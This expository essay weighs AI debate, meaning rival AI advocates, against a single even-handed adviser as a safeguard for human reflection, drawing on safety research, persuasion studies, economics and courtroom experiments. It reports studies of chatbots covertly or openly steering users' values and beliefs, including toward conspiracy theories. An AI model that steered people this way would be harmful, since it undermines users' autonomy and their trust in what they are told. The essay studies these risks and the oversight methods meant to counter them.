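# Competing AI advocates as a safeguard for human reflection

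## What it means for an adviser to steer someone's reflection

Competing AI advocates are AI systems that argue opposite sides of a question for a person who has to decide it. The idea comes from AI safety research, where it is usually called debate. Researchers there want people to be able to check answers from systems that know more than they do, and they hope that two systems assigned opposite sides will expose each other's errors. People also ask chatbots how to live, and an assistant that helps someone think about such a question can also steer their thinking. Perhaps two assistants that disagree would steer it less, or at least let the person notice the steering.

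Reflection here means thinking over one's beliefs, values or choices to decide which to keep. Suppose Ruth, a 52-year-old structural engineer, has a mother who can no longer live alone. Ruth can give up her career to look after her, or keep her job and pay for care. After an evening discussing it with one AI system, she thinks she should leave her job. A week later she puts the same question to two systems, one arguing for leaving and the other for staying, and ends up much less sure. It isn't obvious from which discussion she learned more about what she values.

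### Why a person's approval can mislead

When Ruth thinks a value over and approves of it, the value has her reflective endorsement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) surveys several philosophers' accounts of self-government that are based on something like this. Harry Frankfurt based his on a person's desires about which of her desires should move her to act. Gary Watson based his on her judgments about what is most worth doing, and Michael Bratman added her long-term plans. On all three views, Ruth's wish to care for her mother is her own if she endorses it, but an addict's craving is not his own if he would rather be rid of it.

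Brainwashing could make a person endorse almost anything, so some philosophers also require that the endorsement came about in the right way. But it is very hard to say which ways are right without assuming the notion of self-government they set out to explain.

However that dispute is resolved, a persuasive adviser can make someone's endorsement weaker evidence of what fits their values. Suppose, using invented numbers, that leaving the job best fits the values of half the people in Ruth's position. When they think alone, 80% of that half endorse leaving, as do 20% of the other half. Learning that someone endorses leaving then raises the probability that it best fits her values from 50% to 80%. Now suppose an adviser argues for leaving so persuasively that 95% of the first half and 76% of the second endorse it. The same endorsement now raises the probability to only about 56%. Ruth may feel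 as certain as she would have on her own, but she would probably have endorsed leaving whatever her values were.

The calculation assumes that Ruth already has her values before she reflects, but reflection may partly create them. Even if it does, we learn little about her from an endorsement that the adviser could have produced either way.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in ordinary use, in an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Among other things, it looked for the risk of "inauthentic" value judgments, ones that do not reflect the user's own values. For example, a person who cares about a forest might come out of a chat believing that economic needs should override it, because of pressure she did not notice. Severe risks of this and related kinds appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, more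 often when the subject was relationships or lifestyle. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. Some users who had sent messages that Claude wrote for them later regretted it, with remarks like "it wasn't me". The ratings suggest that immediate approval is a poor test of whether an adviser has respected someone's values. They don't show that considered approval fails in the same way, because a thumbs-up is a quick reaction, far from reflective endorsement.

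### Informing and steering

Not all influence is a problem. If Ruth learns that her employer offers two years of unpaid leave, she should probably revise some of her thinking. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, the political communication researcher Felix Simon (2026) makes the usual distinction between persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation, which gets around that process by deceiving them.

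This is a good first test, but it misses some cases of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* recounts a case from the philosopher Moti Gorin. James stands to inherit if Jacques dies, and he knows that Jacques would see no reason to live if God did not exist. So James gives him arguments against God's existence that James himself thinks are good. Jacques uses his reason fully in following them, accepts the conclusion and kills himself, as James had hoped. James told no lies and offered no bad arguments, yet it seems natural to say that he manipulated Jacques. An adviser can also steer someone, on a smaller scale, by choosing which true facts to mention. For example, an adviser could tell Ruth only true things about her mother's remaining years and never bring up her pension.

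Steering is better defined as moving the outcome of someone's reflection toward an end the adviser has, regardless of the merits. If the facts had been different, an adviser that informs would have raised different points, while one that steers would still have argued for the same conclusion. An AI system's end need not resemble a human motive. It can come from a company's instructions or from training that rewarded agreement with the user.

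The size of a change of mind does not show whether anyone steered it. In the experiments behind *Just the Facts* (2026), people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI system. When the researchers removed the instruction to persuade and left the system to supply relevant facts and counterarguments, belief still fell by 11.6 points, which was not detectably less than with the persuading version. When they removed the facts, belief fell by only 3.8 points. Much of the system's apparent persuasive power therefore seems to have come from information, and a large shift in response to good information is desirable.

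An adviser probably can't inform someone without also influencing them. A surgeon who reports the odds of an operation has to say that 90% survive or that 10% die, and a surgeon who gives both figures has to give one of them first. Patients seem to choose the operation more often when they hear about survival. Since some influence is unavoidable, reflection can be "untainted" only to a degree. That doesn't excuse every influence, however. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of a crowded subway car, where everyone bumps into everyone but it is still wrong to bump a rival for a job out of the door on purpose.

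An experiment close to Ruth's case shows how easily an AI adviser can steer someone. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas, including whether to take a better-paid job in another city or stay where a partner was happy. Before writing, three quarters of them talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The instructions named no values and told the models never to recommend anything. The rest read a fixed AI-written text that laid out the same considerations. Immediately after the conversations, the answers that people who had talked with a model gave to a values questionnaire had moved toward personal focus (roughly, achievement and independence over tradition and concern for others) by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, compared with the readers. All three models moved people in much the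 same direction. People's ratings of the model did not predict who had moved.

The effect had nearly vanished by the next task. The conversations also took a few minutes longer than the reading, and the design cannot separate the effect of the extra time from that of the talking. This wasn't steering under the definition above either, since nobody had given the models an end to pursue. Still, Ruth's question falls on this same axis, and she might well decide before the effect wears off.

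### Swing

Comparing arrangements calls for a number. Call it swing:

swing = P(choose A when the adviser argues A) − P(choose A when the adviser argues B)

Suppose 200 people face Ruth's choice and an experimenter splits them at random into two groups of 100. With the first group, the adviser argues for leaving the job, and 70 people choose to leave. With the second, it argues for staying, and 45 choose to leave. The swing is 70 − 45, or 25 percentage points. A swing of zero means that the side the adviser takes makes no difference to how many people leave. At 100 points, everyone chooses the side the adviser argues for, and a negative swing means that its arguments backfire.

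The experiment needs both halves. If the adviser had only argued for leaving, and more people left than would have without advice, the reasons for leaving might simply have been good ones. With both halves, the merits of the case stay the same and only the adviser's side differs, so the gap shows how much whoever picks the side can change the outcome. A large swing can occur even when listeners are careful, because a person who hears only the good reasons for leaving will sensibly lean toward leaving. Swing measures how much room there is to steer people, not whether anyone is using it.

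An adviser can also steer people without changing their average accuracy, the measure most debate experiments report. Suppose 60% of people answer a factual question correctly on their own. An adviser raises that to 90% when it argues for the right answer and lowers it to 30% when it argues for the wrong one. If it argues each side half the time, average accuracy stays at 60% and the adviser appears to have had no effect, even though accuracy differs by 60 points depending on which side it argues.

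In a debate both answers always have an advocate, so the formula needs a small change. A comparable figure comes from having the two advocates swap sides and measuring how far people's choices follow the advocate rather than the answer.

### How far one chatbot moves people

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which AI systems argued either for or against a conspiracy theory that the listener was unsure about. Across 3,996 Americans, the AI shifted belief substantially in whichever direction it was assigned. People it had talked toward a conspiracy theory also reported more trust in AI than people it had talked out of one, which is another reason not to treat people's approval of an adviser as evidence that it advised them well.

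The best current estimate of how much AI persuasion shifts opinion outside a one-off survey comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert arguing moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the one open conversation.

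Neither figure is a swing, because the chatbot only argued against what people already thought. Doubling the 21 would probably overstate the swing, since there is less room to push someone further into a view they already hold. Velez and colleagues find the result fairly reassuring for democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone to sit through open persuasion, and survey experiments that assign people to it therefore likely exaggerate the danger. For reflection, cases like Ruth's, where someone wants advice, are less reassuring. She started the conversation herself and wants it to inform her decision, though she never asked for a one-sided argument. She might also meet a strong persuader, since Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI now out-argues champion debaters in text.

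Results conflict on whether a chatbot with no side to argue also shifts people's opinions. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a clear effect when researchers told a model to argue a side and none when it only gave information. In the spoken conversations of *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), opinions shifted even without an instruction to persuade. The safest reading is that assigning a side makes a chatbot's influence larger and more predictable, but leaving the side out doesn't reliably eliminate that influence.

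### Four ways to advise Ruth

Ruth could get her advice in at least four ways.

| Arrangement | Systems | Assigned sides | What Ruth hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | One | One side, wrong half the time | A case for leaving or a case for staying, as if by coin toss |
| Even-handed adviser | One | None | An attempt to present every side fairly |
| Debate | Two | Opposite sides | A case for each choice, with replies |
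| Model pluralism | Several, separately built | None | Several views that may or may not agree |

The first row needs a warning, because consultancy is the usual baseline in debate experiments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), by Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, people acted as judges, deciding whether claims about COVID-19 were true after three rounds of argument. In the debate condition, two copies of OpenAI's model GPT-4o argued for opposite answers, and the judge could question both. In the consultancy condition, a single copy argued for a randomly assigned answer, so it was wrong about half the time. Random assignment makes sense because one side of a debate is always wrong, and comparing debate with a consultant who was always right would be unfair to debate.

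But the result is a partisan who argues just as hard for a falsehood as for the truth. Anyone who always followed such a consultant would be right half the time, which is no better than guessing and much worse than following an honest assistant that gets 90% of such questions right. So when debate beats consultancy, it beats an adviser whose agenda has nothing to do with the truth. Such advisers are a real danger and worth guarding against, but Ruth is using an assistant that is trying to help her, and a win over consultancy doesn't show whether debate would do better than that assistant.

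### Necessary, sufficient or a help

The claim that opposing advocates protect reflection has several versions. In one, opposition is necessary because reflection with AI is always too easy to steer without a second system arguing the other way. A single even-handed adviser that people could rely on, and that left little room for steering, would refute this version. In another, opposition is sufficient, so once Ruth has heard both advocates, her conclusion can safely count as her own. This version fails if the better arguer tends to win whichever side it takes, or if neither advocate mentions that Ruth has a brother who could share the care.

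The modest version of the claim is that opposition helps in some conditions and by some amount. This is the easiest of the three versions to believe. A proper test would compare debate with the best single adviser available, rather than with a consultant who is wrong half the time.

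## The case for competing advocates

The idea that opposition improves judgment is much older than AI. Its best-known defence is in *On Liberty* (1859), by the English philosopher John Stuart Mill. Mill thought that someone who can't answer the reasons on the other side has no real grounds for preferring their own opinion, even if it is true. They are relying on authority or on what they feel inclined to believe. He believed that on most subjects outside mathematics, finding the truth means weighing one set of reasons against another, which a person who knows only one set can't do.

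Mill also thought it wasn't enough for students to hear opposing arguments from their own teachers, who would present them alongside refutations. Students had to hear them from people who believed them and would defend them as well as they could. Otherwise they would never hear the other side's most persuasive case. This is perhaps the best reason to doubt a single even-handed adviser. When one AI system sets out both cases for Ruth, it also determines how strong each looks. If it is biased toward leaving the job, it may make a weaker case for staying than a real supporter would.

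An AI advocate doesn't meet Mill's condition either. It will argue for leaving or for staying depending on its instructions, so it hardly believes what it says. But Mill allowed a substitute when an important truth has no real opponents. We should imagine some and give them the strongest arguments a skilled devil's advocate could devise. AI advocates can supply those arguments, but not the evidence that comes with sincere belief. An advocate's fluent case for leaving shows Ruth only that such a case can be made. She would learn something about the choice itself from a neighbour who gave up a job to care for a parent and still thinks ten years later that it was right.

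Mill expected argument to help calmer bystanders who listen to both sides, and to help committed partisans little. Ruth has a lot at stake, but she hasn't made up her mind, so she is probably closer to the bystander.

### The debate game

Mill was writing about arguments that an educated listener could follow. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, wanted something more ambitious. They were working at OpenAI and looking for a way to train AI systems that know more than the people who judge them. Their proposal is a game for two AI agents and a human judge:

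1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.
5. One agent's win is the other's loss.

The last rule makes the game "zero-sum". Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents when both are honest. But nobody can define honesty precisely enough in advance to reward it, and if both agents were rewarded for seeming honest, they could settle on lies that fit together.

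"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on vacation. One agent, Alice, proposes Alaska, and the other, Bob, proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would pick it. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them can't say anything more that would change the judge's mind. The judge never hears most of the possible arguments, such as those about Bali's beaches or Alaska's mild summers. But if both agents argue as well as possible, the line of argument they choose is evidence about how all the others would have gone.

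The case for competing advocates depends on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar's story has to fit every fact the opponent might bring up, and the opponent needs to find only one that doesn't fit. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph that both agents can see and the judge can't. Alice truthfully says that it shows a cat, while Bob says it shows a dog. Alice marks a small rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob can't admit this, so he says the green is grass that the dog is playing in. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and now Bob needs another lie. Eventually they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice can reveal to the judge. Irving and colleagues played this game informally with human players and found it extremely difficult to lie and win.

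"AI safety via debate" also reports a small experiment without people. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from only a few pixels. With six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest agent and a lying agent took turns choosing the pixels, accuracy rose to 88.9%. Some of that gain came from a rule that made the liar name its false digit in advance, which left the judge only two digits to choose between. Without the rule, accuracy was 74.4%. The experiment did not test a single adviser for comparison. An honest agent choosing all six pixels would presumably have done better than the debate, and a lying one much worse. The agents also could not lie about a pixel's colour, whereas advocates who argue in words can make false claims.

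The premise is less secure for a decision like Ruth's. She has many considerations of moderate weight, and finding a mistake in one doesn't defeat the rest, whereas one pixel can settle whether a photograph shows a cat. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters could state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only when the speaker has overstated it. They add that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, and that only experiments can show whether such debates work.

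They also meant debate mainly as a way to train AI systems. A trained system could simply give its answer, with no debate for the user to read. So if the method works, it might produce a more honest single adviser.

### What a limited judge can check

Irving and colleagues support their proposal with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much time or memory it takes to solve them. They replace the human judge with a computer program, H, that follows its rules without error but has only a modest amount of time. (Formally, its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the question.)

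If H answers a question q alone, it can handle only the problems in the class known as P, which a computer can solve quickly. Now give H one very capable adviser, who offers a solution x for H to check. H can then handle the class NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check even if they are hard to find. A large sudoku is like this, since filling it in may take hours but checking a finished grid takes a minute. In symbols, the answer to q is yes if

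∃x H(q, x) = 1,

which means that there is some x that H accepts.

With two debaters, Alice makes a statement x and Bob makes a reply y. Alice wins if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

which means that she has a statement that H accepts whatever Bob replies. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all" to the formula. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question (again, as a polynomial), perfect play settles every problem in the class PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. They include finding perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, so a second debater would greatly extend what the same judge can decide.

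Counting prime numbers shows where the extra power comes from. There are 82,025 primes up to 1,048,576. Suppose Alice claims that there are 82,100. The judge can add and subtract, and can test whether one number is prime, but has no time to test a million of them. So the judge asks Alice how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range. She says 43,390, which is correct. That commits her to 38,710 in the upper half, where there are actually 38,635. Bob points to the upper half, and Alice has to split that count in the same way. However she splits a false total, at least one of the parts must be false. After 20 halvings they are arguing about one number, and the judge tests it. Doubling the range would add only one more round.

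The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge never makes a mistake in the final check. The example also relies on the fact that a wrong total always contains a wrong part, so somebody can trace the error down to a part small enough to check. It isn't obvious that Ruth's question breaks up like this. Her advocates might trace their disagreement to whether a year of her mother's company is worth a promotion, and no quick test would settle that for her.

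Irving and colleagues describe the complexity results only as analogies. They think that above some level of judging ability, debate is limited mainly by how capable the debaters are, but they don't know whether people reach that level. People tend to accept bad arguments for conclusions they already believe, so a judge who starts with a false belief may keep it whatever the reply. A long debate may also be too much to follow, even if every step is simple. Irving and colleagues propose some remedies, including a majority vote among several judges. They also give a warning sign that a debate isn't working, which is that the judge's opinion still swings with each new statement at the end. Ruth could check for this herself. If she agrees with whichever advocate spoke last, she shouldn't put much weight on her conclusion.

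### What interested parties reveal

Economists studying lobbying and courts had already asked when rival parties will bring out all the relevant facts. Suppose ten facts bear on Ruth's decision, and she can check each one. Six favour leaving her job and four favour staying. For simplicity, assume she starts with even odds that leaving best fits her values, the facts are independent, and each should change the odds by a factor of 2.

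A trusting listener takes what she hears at face value and doesn't ask what is missing. If one adviser argues for leaving and gives Ruth only the six favourable facts, her odds become 2⁶, or 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%. If an adviser argues for staying and gives her only the other four, her odds become 1 to 16, or about 6%. Neither has told her anything false, but her probability differs by more than 90 percentage points depending on which one she hears. If both speak, her odds are 64 to 16, or 4 to 1, a probability of 80%, whichever system argues for which side.

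A suspicious listener could reach the same conclusion with only one adviser. Suppose Ruth knows that there are ten relevant facts, that the adviser knows them all, and that it is trying to persuade her to leave. If it gives her only six, she can infer that the other four favour staying and arrive at 4 to 1 without hearing them. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) shows that competition may be unnecessary when listeners understand the adviser's motives and know a good deal about the subject. But Ruth probably doesn't know how many facts bear on caring for an elderly parent, which is partly why she asked for advice.

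Milgrom and Roberts find that competition isn't generally enough for listeners who are less suspicious or less well informed. But when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce, or even remove, the listener's need to know the subject beforehand and to see through the parties' strategies. This is the strongest support economics gives to competing advocates, because the result applies to the people who most need protection.

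Competition can also improve the search for facts. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) consider investigators whose pay depends on the final decision because nobody can observe how hard they looked. If a single investigator finds equally strong evidence for leaving and for staying, the decision is the same as if they had found nothing. So a single investigator who has found evidence for one side does better to stop looking. If two investigators each earn a reward when their own side wins, both have a reason to keep looking.

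AI systems don't earn wages, but the rewards used in training may have a similar effect, for example if they favour quick, confident answers. But a chatbot's user can request a search with little effort or expense. Ruth could get some of the benefit of competing advocates by asking a single adviser to go back and look for reasons on the other side.

An advocate's silence can also be informative. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares an arbitrator who listens to two opposing parties with one who investigates alone. Even when the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties, listening to them gives strictly better results, because the arbitrator can decide which party has to prove its case and count that party's silence against it.

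A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose one medical report would settle whether Ruth should leave, and is equally likely to favour leaving or staying. The advocate for leaving has a 90% chance of finding the report, the advocate for staying has a 50% chance, and each will show it to Ruth only if it supports their side. If neither shows it to her, the report probably favours staying, because the advocate for leaving would very likely have found a favourable one. The probability is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%. Ruth would choose correctly 95% of the time by reasoning this way. If she searched alone with a 70% chance of finding the report, she would have to guess whenever she didn't find it, and would choose correctly 85% of the time.

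In this version, the whole gain comes from one advocate being better informed than the other. If each had a 70% chance of finding the report, Ruth would be right 85% of the time, the same as she would be alone. She also has to know which advocate is better informed. If she mistook one for the other, she would be right only 75% of the time. People who consult two chatbots will rarely know which is better informed.

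Other models are less favourable to advocates. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, assume that a court hearing two parties bases its estimate on the most favourable piece of evidence from each, while a neutral investigator averages all the evidence. They find that neither method is always better. One reason to expect this is that the value of extreme cases depends on how the evidence is spread. The midpoint between the two extremes estimates the centre well when the evidence lies evenly across a range, but the average is better when most of it sits near the middle with a few extreme exceptions. Ruth's advocates might tell her about the happiest family carer and the most miserable one, when she would learn more from how the typical carer is doing.

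### When the ten facts are not enough

Ruth's figure of 4 to 1 depends on facts she can check, advocates who have equal access to those facts and whose interests really are opposed, and her ability to weigh what she hears. The table shows what a trusting listener concludes when she hears something other than the ten facts.

| What Ruth hears | Odds that leaving is best | Probability |
|---|---|---|
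| All ten facts | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Six facts for leaving, plus four real and four invented facts for staying | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Three of the six facts for leaving, and all four for staying | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| Four facts for each side | 1 to 1 | 50% |

If Ruth can't check the facts, an advocate who invents four more reasons for staying can reverse her conclusion. The other advocate can deny them, but she has only one system's word against another's. Irving and colleagues' premise helps here only if the denial leads to something she can verify, as the argument about the cat leads to a pixel. Some false arguments may also be too complicated for an honest opponent to refute in the time available.

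Unequal access does similar damage without any lying. If only one system can read Ruth's pension documents, half the reasons for leaving might never come up. An advocate that has all the facts but argues badly could have much the same effect. Irving and colleagues say that debate needs agents of roughly equal strength, since a much stronger one might tell lies that the other can't refute. They suggest using two copies of the same model.

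The rules, as well as the advocates, can produce a tie. A limit of four points each is fair to the advocates, but it makes a case of six facts against four look evenly balanced to Ruth. Irving and colleagues describe a possible solution, in which one advocate summarises all the evidence and the other may challenge any part of the summary. They say this works perfectly when considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but may not work in general.

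Fully opposed interests are harder to arrange than they look. Suppose the eleventh fact is that Ruth's brother could help with the care, which would let her keep her job and work fewer hours. This weakens both the case for leaving and the case for staying as she is. If each advocate gains only when Ruth chooses its own option, neither has any reason to mention the brother. They compete over two options but share an interest in keeping her from considering a third. One company might also run both systems and earn more the longer she keeps talking. Either system could then win the argument without ever suggesting that she stop and phone her brother.

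The original debate game accounts for the brother better than a debate with assigned sides, because its agents choose their own answers and one of them could propose sharing the care and win. Assigning sides makes experiments easier to run and guarantees that Ruth hears a case for each option. But somebody then has to choose the options beforehand, and that person has a good deal of influence over what she decides.

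Finally, Ruth has to be able to weigh what she hears. Suppose three of the six facts for leaving are that her mother is lonely, that her mother says she is lonely, and that she sees nobody on weekdays. These are nearly the same fact. If Ruth counts them as one, she has four facts on each side and even odds, but if she counts them as three, she still concludes that the odds are 4 to 1 for leaving. A good opponent would point out the repetition. Having an opponent can reduce Ruth's need to be suspicious of the advocates, but she still has to understand the opponent's reply.

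### Arguing back

Someone with only one adviser could supply the opposing side by objecting to what it says. People seem to do this less when they think they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments that Tomaino ran with a colleague, Jung. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. The researchers told some of them that they were talking with a chatbot and others that they were talking with another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies, with instructions to persuade each person of the opposite of their starting view. The people who thought they were talking with an AI argued back less and were persuaded more.

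In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a person. Many said this was because AI couldn't really hold an opinion, or because its position was fixed in advance. Tomaino concludes that people saw little point in trying to persuade it, so they raised fewer objections and became more open to its view.

If this is right, a second advocate could be especially useful with AI, because it would raise the objections that people no longer bother to raise themselves. The evidence for this benefit is indirect. The design that Tomaino describes randomized whom people thought they were talking to but not how much they argued, so the lack of arguing may not explain all of the extra persuasion. The conversations also had only one persuader. Hearing a machine's objection might do less for Ruth than working out her own, and she might contribute even less with two systems already arguing.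 She would then rely on the two advocates to find the right objections, including any that depend on facts about her life she hasn't told them.

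## The case for one even-handed adviser, alone or with a critic

Neither of Ruth's advocates had any reason to mention her brother. An adviser with no side to defend could mention him in its first answer. It could also tell her that one option looks clearly better, or that a reason it just gave her is weak. An advocate will rarely do either, because advocates win by persuading the listener, which they can do without being accurate.

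One adviser also takes less of Ruth's time. If two advocates make three statements each, she has six to read and compare, on top of her job and caring for her mother.

An even-handed adviser, however, could either give both options equal space or make each look as strong as the facts warrant. Equal space can make a lopsided case look balanced, as a limit of four points per side did with Ruth's ten facts. The second approach avoids this mistake but gives the adviser more power, because the adviser decides how strong each option should look. Mill had the same worry about teachers who present both sides themselves.

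### What developers ask of an assistant

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), OpenAI announced a revision and explained that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of the revised document's five core values is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

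The passage of OpenAI's Model Spec closest to Ruth's case, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, is about people who might want something different after more thought. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the sender might later regret. The model may mention the possible regret and help the person reflect, but it should not treat its guess about their eventual decision as a decision they have already made. So an assistant could ask Ruth whether she has thought about her pension, and would then leave the choice to her.

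This prevents the assistant from steering Ruth by acting on its own theory of what she really wants. It protects her less against subtler steering, because her decision has dozens of consequences that she might have overlooked, and the assistant has to choose which few to raise. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance for difficult cases.

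*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists two principles for matters of opinion from an earlier version of the document, "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". Both were "user-level" principles, which users can explicitly override. Ruth could therefore turn her even-handed adviser into an advocate by asking it to argue for staying. Companies that build products on the model can also direct it, within OpenAI's limits, so the chatbot on a care home's website may be the same model under quite different instructions.

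Mowshowitz contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. Rules are easier to check from outside, but good character might cope better with cases that nobody foresaw.

Whichever approach a developer takes, these documents describe its aims, and someone still has to test whether the assistant meets them. One simple test is to ask for help arguing that Ruth should leave, then for help arguing that she should stay, and compare the quality of the two answers and the number of caveats in each. This would catch an assistant that helps one side more willingly, but it wouldn't show whether the assistant gives the two cases their proper weight when Ruth asks what to do.

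### Two partisans or one neutral investigator

Lawyers have argued about a similar choice for at least a century. In English and American courts, each side calls its own witnesses and questions the other side's, while in much of continental Europe the judge does most of the questioning. In the 1970s, psychologists and lawyers began running experiments to compare partisan and neutral arrangements.

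In 1972, John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind published one of these experiments, which tested whether hearing two partisans helps people who already lean one way. The legal scholar Mirjan Damaska (1975) describes it in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*. College students acted as judges and had to decide whether a man who had responded with force to an assault in a tavern had acted in lawful self-defence. They heard 50 short statements of fact, half favourable to him and half damaging. For some judges, one student read the damaging facts as prosecutor and another read the favourable ones as defence counsel. For the others, a single student read all 50, still sorted into the two groups. The researchers had led half of the judges to expect that the man was guilty.

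Judges who expected guilt were significantly more likely to find the defendant guilty when one person read everything. The difference was largest partway through, when they had heard only the damaging facts. The number of readers did not significantly affect the verdicts of judges without that expectation. This favours advocates. If Ruth already feels that a good daughter would leave her job, a single adviser's list of reasons for leaving may strengthen that feeling before she reaches the reasons for staying.

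Damaska accepted the results but thought they revealed little about courts. The judges received finished facts and had no reason to doubt any of them, so the experiment compared closing speeches more than ways to find out what happened. It also had no correct verdict, so the judges who followed their bias might have been right, and fewer convictions didn't necessarily mean fewer mistakes. Above all, the neutral version left out the judge who asks the questions, which Damaska considered the essence of the continental system. He concluded only that in close cases, a summary by two people counteracts an expectation of guilt better than a summary by one.

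His first and last objections matter less for AI advice than for courts. A chatbot that lists the reasons for leaving and then the reasons for staying does much the same as the student who read all 50 facts. But Ruth can interrupt to ask about her pension, which nobody in the experiment could do, and that makes her more like the continental judge. Damaska points out, though, that a judge needs some early theory of the case to ask useful questions, and may then be more receptive to answers that fit it. Ruth's questions could likewise lead an even-handed adviser toward the conclusion she started with.

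*Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) examined which facts reach the judge. In the experiment, 104 first-year law students acted as lawyers in a similar case. Each could buy facts from the experimenter in five rounds, at a rising price, and then choose which to pass on. Half were partisans, who believed that their pay depended partly on a favourable verdict. The researchers told the other half to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, and their pay did not depend on the result. The researchers also controlled what share of the facts favoured each side.

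Neutral investigators passed on almost exactly the mixture they had found, while partisans passed on almost nothing that hurt their client. The table gives approximate figures for what the judge would have received from each combination.

| Share of the facts found that favoured side A | Passed on by two neutral investigators | Passed on by a partisan for A and a neutral investigator | Passed on by two partisans |
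|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 33% | 36% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| 75% | 75% | 88% | 64% |

When the facts were lopsided, two partisans made the case look closer than it was, mostly because the weaker side searched more. Partisans with only 25% of the facts in their favour bought about 25 to 28 facts on average, against 19 to 22 for neutral investigators in the same position. Partisans with half or more of the facts in their favour searched no harder than neutral investigators. Overall, partisan pairs gave the judge 18 or 19 different facts and neutral pairs gave about 20, which was not a reliable difference. This partly supports Dewatripont and Tirole's argument that rival investigators search harder, but only for the side with the weaker case.

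In a lopsided case, a judge who simply counted facts would have seen the stronger side lead by about ten facts with two neutral investigators and by about five with two partisans. Lind and colleagues see a possible benefit in the smaller lead, because the first facts anyone finds may be unrepresentative by chance and the weaker side's extra search helps to correct for that. But if the first facts are representative, the extra search makes the better case look weaker than it is. It is hard to say which situation is more common in AI advice. The correction is less useful if a system can easily search thoroughly for both sides.

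In the middle column of the table, the partisan's side gained about ten percentage points whatever the original mixture, so people who check a partisan's advice with a neutral source may still be swayed by it. If Ruth talks to a care home's sales chatbot and then to an honest assistant, she shouldn't expect the assistant to cancel out the chatbot's influence.

The experiment has two important gaps. The students worked in separate cubicles and never answered each other, so it didn't test whether rebuttal exposes bad arguments, which is the main hope behind debate. The researchers also arranged for the neutral investigators to have no stake in the outcome, whereas an AI system may lean toward one option even when its instructions tell it to be fair.

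### When the advocate questions the witness

Partisans can also change the evidence itself. Damaska considered this one of the most serious drawbacks of the adversary system. A lawyer who prepares a witness has a one-sided view of the case, and the witness may unconsciously fill gaps in memory with details that fit that view. By the trial, those additions can feel to the witness like real memories.

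In *Adversary Pretrial Procedures and Testimonial Evidence*, Sheppard and Vidmar (1980) tested how interviews with partisan and neutral lawyers affect testimony. They ran two studies, with 52 and 51 students as witnesses. Each witness watched a film of a fight, and then another student, playing either a partisan or a neutral lawyer, interviewed them. The witnesses testified a week after seeing the film. Those who had talked to a partisan shifted their testimony toward that lawyer's client, and the shift affected people who heard the testimony and knew nothing else about the case. The effect depended heavily on how aggressive, or "Machiavellian", the lawyer was. Partisans who scored low on this trait often ended up with testimony that hurt their own client. Sheppard and Vidmar suspected that trained lawyers would have a larger effect, though real courts may have safeguards that the simulation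 lacked.

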